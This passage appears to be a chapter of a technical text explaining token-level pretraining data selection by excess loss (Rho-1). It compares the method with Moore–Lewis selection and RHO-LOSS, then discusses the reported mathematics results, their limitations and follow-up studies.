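The log-ratio can also filter text that people have already written, with no reward and no sampling from the model. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, used it to choose which tokens of a pretraining corpus a model should learn from. They first train a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. Each corpus token $x_t$ then gets a score, which they call its excess loss:

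$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_t) = -\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\ell_t.$$

A token's loss is its negative log-likelihood, so its excess loss, the trained model's loss minus the reference model's, is the log-ratio with its sign flipped. The excess loss is positive when the reference model gives the token the higher probability.

In each batch, the program ranks the $N$ tokens by excess loss, keeps the top share $k$, and averages the ordinary loss over those alone:

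$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{kN} \sum_{t=1}^{N} I_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for the tokens it keeps and 0 for the rest. The model still processes the whole text, so a token outside the top share remains part of the context for later tokens.

### From sentences to tokens

The score long predates large language models. In *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Moore and Lewis (2010) searched a general corpus of 3.4 billion tokens for text resembling the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained one small model on the proceedings and another on a random sample of the general corpus. For each sentence, they subtracted the general model's loss per word from the parliamentary model's, and kept the sentences with the lowest values. This difference is the average log-ratio per word, with the parliamentary model as the reference.

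They justify the ratio with Bayes' rule. If the general corpus contains a hidden part that resembles the proceedings, the probability that a sentence belongs to that part is proportional to the sentence's probability under the parliamentary model divided by its probability under the general one. The log-ratio had to be divided by sentence length, because the total mostly tracked length and selecting by it was not significantly better than choosing at random.

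A model trained on less than 7 per cent of the general corpus reached a perplexity of 101 on new proceedings, against 135 for a model trained on all of it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Selecting by the parliamentary model's loss alone gave 124. The second model therefore improves the selection by discounting sentences that would have a low loss under any model. But the score only compares two corpora, so if both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and none can be ranked above another, as an abstract in Ohio State University's *Clippers 10/13* points out.

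Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived the same difference from another goal. They wanted the training example that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set $H$. Let $D$ be the data the model has already trained on, and $y$ the label of a candidate example. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log P(H \mid D, y) - \log P(H \mid D) = \log P(y \mid D, H) - \log P(y \mid D).$$

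The same symmetry linked hints and responses in self-distillation. The left side is the gain on the held-out set $H$ from training on the example. The right side is the negated log-ratio, where the reference is a model that has also trained on $H$, so we can compute the gain without training on each candidate.

The practical version, RHO-LOSS, uses a small reference model trained on $H$ alone. This saves a lot of compute but makes the score less accurate. On handwritten digits, its ranking correlated at only 0.51 with the ranking from a much more exact calculation. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with unreliable labels, it still matched ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps on average. Selecting by high loss alone did badly there, probably because mislabeled images also have high losses.

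Lin and colleagues acknowledge that excess loss is mathematically identical to RHO-LOSS, but they apply it to single tokens instead of whole examples. The reference model in RHO-LOSS estimates how much a model could learn about an example from similar data, while in Rho-1 it represents the kind of text the developer wants, as in Moore–Lewis selection.

### Four kinds of token

The motivation for Rho-1 was an observation about ordinary training. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by the change along that line:

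| Loss during training | Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Change below −0.2 | 26% |
| Rises | Change above 0.2 | 12% |
| Stays low | Smaller change, final loss at or below average | 51% |
| Stays high | Smaller change, final loss above average | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens became clearly easier to predict. The team regards tokens whose loss stays low as already learned and suspects that those whose loss stays high are inherently unpredictable. Many of the tokens with strongly fluctuating losses came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

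The algorithm does not sort tokens into these four kinds, because that would require a complete training run before it could select anything. It uses excess loss instead, which it can compute at once. This difference between the two models' losses is small if the token is already learned, since both losses are low, or if it is unpredictable, since both are high. It is large when the reference model predicts the token well and the model being trained does not yet.

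### Results with a mathematical reference

For mathematics, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model for three passes over 0.5 billion tokens, a mix of curated data and synthetic data from GPT models. The trained model started from the same base model as the reference. Of the 15 billion training tokens, they kept 60 per cent (9 billion) in the loss for TinyLlama and 70 per cent (10.5 billion) for Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

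| | Before | All tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 13.4% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The larger model came close to DeepSeekMath-7B, which averaged 68.4 per cent after training on 500 billion tokens. In a more general test, the team trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of open datasets. Selection improved the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 per cent compared with training on every token.

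The gains shrank after both versions were fine-tuned on 69,000 worked solutions that use a calculator-like tool. On MATH, the advantage of selection fell from 11.6 points to 2.2 for TinyLlama and from 8.8 to 3.4 for Mistral. Part of the original advantage may therefore have been familiarity with worked solutions, which any model gains from this fine-tuning.

The main comparison also does not separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of access to better data. The selective run used the 0.5 billion high-quality tokens through the reference model, while the run on all tokens did not use them at all. The main results include neither the reference model's own score nor a baseline trained directly on that data.

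A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. The reference trained only on OpenWebMath itself, and the program dropped tokens for which the reference had a high loss or high entropy. This raised TinyLlama's average on six of the tests from 21.5 to 24.8 per cent. With the reference trained on high-quality data, the average on the same six tests was 44.1 per cent. The scoring rule also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference's training data, but most of the gain seems to depend on what the reference learned from the better data.

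### A mask instead of a reward

The average log-ratio is the reverse KL only when the trained model writes the text. If $q$ is the distribution of the corpus, the average excess loss is instead

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ell_t] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is a difference between two divergences, and it can have either sign. It is positive when the reference predicts the corpus better than the trained model does. It is zero when both predict the corpus equally well, even if their predictions are quite different.

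The ratio affects the gradient only through the mask, which gives each token a weight of 1 or 0 before averaging. Unlike the weights in a policy gradient, these weights are never negative, so they never directly push a token's probability down.

In the three-token example, the excess losses of A, B and C are −0.336, 0.405 and 0.693, equal to the advantages in on-policy distillation. Distillation penalises A when the student generates it, but if pretraining keeps only the tokens with a positive excess loss, an A in the corpus has no effect and a B or C gets an ordinary training step.

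A can still become less likely, because raising the probability of B or C lowers A's, and no step on A raises it again. This may be why Lin and colleagues saw the loss on unselected tokens rise significantly. They observed no harm from this, but suggest adding an ordinary loss on general text as a precaution.

Ordinary training moves the model towards the frequencies of the corpus, but such a rule with a cut-off at zero moves it towards the reference. The program stops training on B once the model's probability for B reaches the reference's 0.3, however often B occurs. One of the distillation variants described earlier applies nearly the same rule to the student's own text, reinforcing only tokens with a teacher-minus-student difference above 0.8. Rho-1 is less strict because it keeps a fixed share of each batch, so its cut-off can fall below zero.

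### Why a high score does not mean good text

Excess loss measures how much better the reference predicts a token than the trained model does now. There are several possible reasons for that, and the quality of the text is only one of them. Suppose the two models have these losses:

| Token | Trained model | Reference | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a common phrase | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Next step of a derivation | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
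| Digit of a random serial number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| The same digit, memorised by the reference | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Date in a good history article | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The derivation and the memorised digit have the same score, although only the derivation is worth learning. If a passage from the reference model's training data also appears in the corpus, the reference model may predict even its random details, and selection then favours those details. Training the reference model for three passes over its data makes this more likely. Lin and colleagues mention using several reference models as a way to reduce overfitting.

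RHO-LOSS includes a more direct precaution for when there is no separate held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues split the training data in half, train a reference model on each half, and score every example with the one not trained on it, so no example gains an advantage from having been memorised. The same split would work for a text corpus, as long as duplicates of a passage stay in the same half.

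Low scores are just as ambiguous. The phrase scores zero because the trained model has already learned it, and the history article scores below zero because the reference model predicts history text poorly. The scores also change during training, as token scores in DPO do.

For fine-tuning, *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) objects that selecting tokens by loss changes assumes a noise-free reference dataset. Base models are often already strong, so it is hard to find data good enough to guide them. The paper also argues that earlier work never showed its reference data to be nearly free of noisy tokens.

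### Later tests and extensions

The evidence for selecting tokens by excess loss is stronger for steering continued pretraining towards a known domain than for reducing the compute needed for pretraining in general. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and say that very large models may learn to ignore irrelevant tokens without help. The choice of reference mattered even at the scale they tested. With TinyLlama as the reference for Llama-2-7B, the average score rose by only 0.9 points, from 43.5 to 44.4 per cent.

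*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) included Rho-1 as a baseline when training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on a general corpus. Rho-1 averaged 38.53 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 38.52 for ordinary training. This suggests that Rho-1's gains don't carry over automatically to general pretraining. It doesn't contradict the results on mathematics, because the model was very small, there was no target domain, and the paper proposes a competing method.

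Their own method needs no reference. It keeps the tokens with the highest loss or entropy under the trained model, which RHO-LOSS treats as possible noise, but it drops only the lowest 5 to 20 per cent at each stage of selection. The better variant averaged 39.35 per cent, less than one point above ordinary training. Standard errors on single benchmarks were as high as 5 points, so this is weak evidence that the reference is unnecessary.

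None of these methods saved time in that study. Ordinary training reached the target validation loss in 5.3 hours, Bal and colleagues' variants took 9.9 to 11.7 hours, and Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as the variants. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains why masking tokens saves so little. The forward pass has to cover the full text to provide context, and standard software still runs the backward pass through every layer at every position. Rho-1's "9 billion tokens" therefore took about as much compute as 15 billion, plus the compute for training the reference model and scoring with it. Dropping whole examples does save compute, but selecting them uses some too. *No Train No Gain* (2023) counted RHO-LOSS's extra forward passes as part of the training budget, and Lin and colleagues cite it as finding such selection inefficient.

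Other work applies the score to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) says that reference-based selection substantially outperforms training on all the data, but that more practical and flexible methods are needed. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) computes the difference in loss between two models for each token, then combines these differences to choose whole examples, as Moore and Lewis chose sentences.

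*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) replaced about 10 per cent of training tokens with wrong words that were likely under a small language model. It then removed the loss at exactly those positions, as if a score had identified them perfectly. Masking undid none of the damage. One model ended slightly worse than without the mask, and the other about the same.

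The wrong words did most of their harm as context. Masking the loss on a wrong word stops the model from learning to predict that word, but the model still learns to predict the following text from it. When Yuan and colleagues instead kept the loss on every token and added a marker to the input at the same positions, they removed about 40 per cent of the damage. This result undermines the claim that dropping a noisy token's loss removes the effect of the noise. However, the experiment did not test excess loss, and Rho-1 may gain more from favouring mathematical tokens than from removing errors.

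Developers can also remove a token from the context by replacing it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a classifier instead of a log-ratio to find tokens related to a capability the model should not acquire, with biomedical text as the test case. One version only masks the loss on these tokens, and another also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model cannot use them to predict later tokens.
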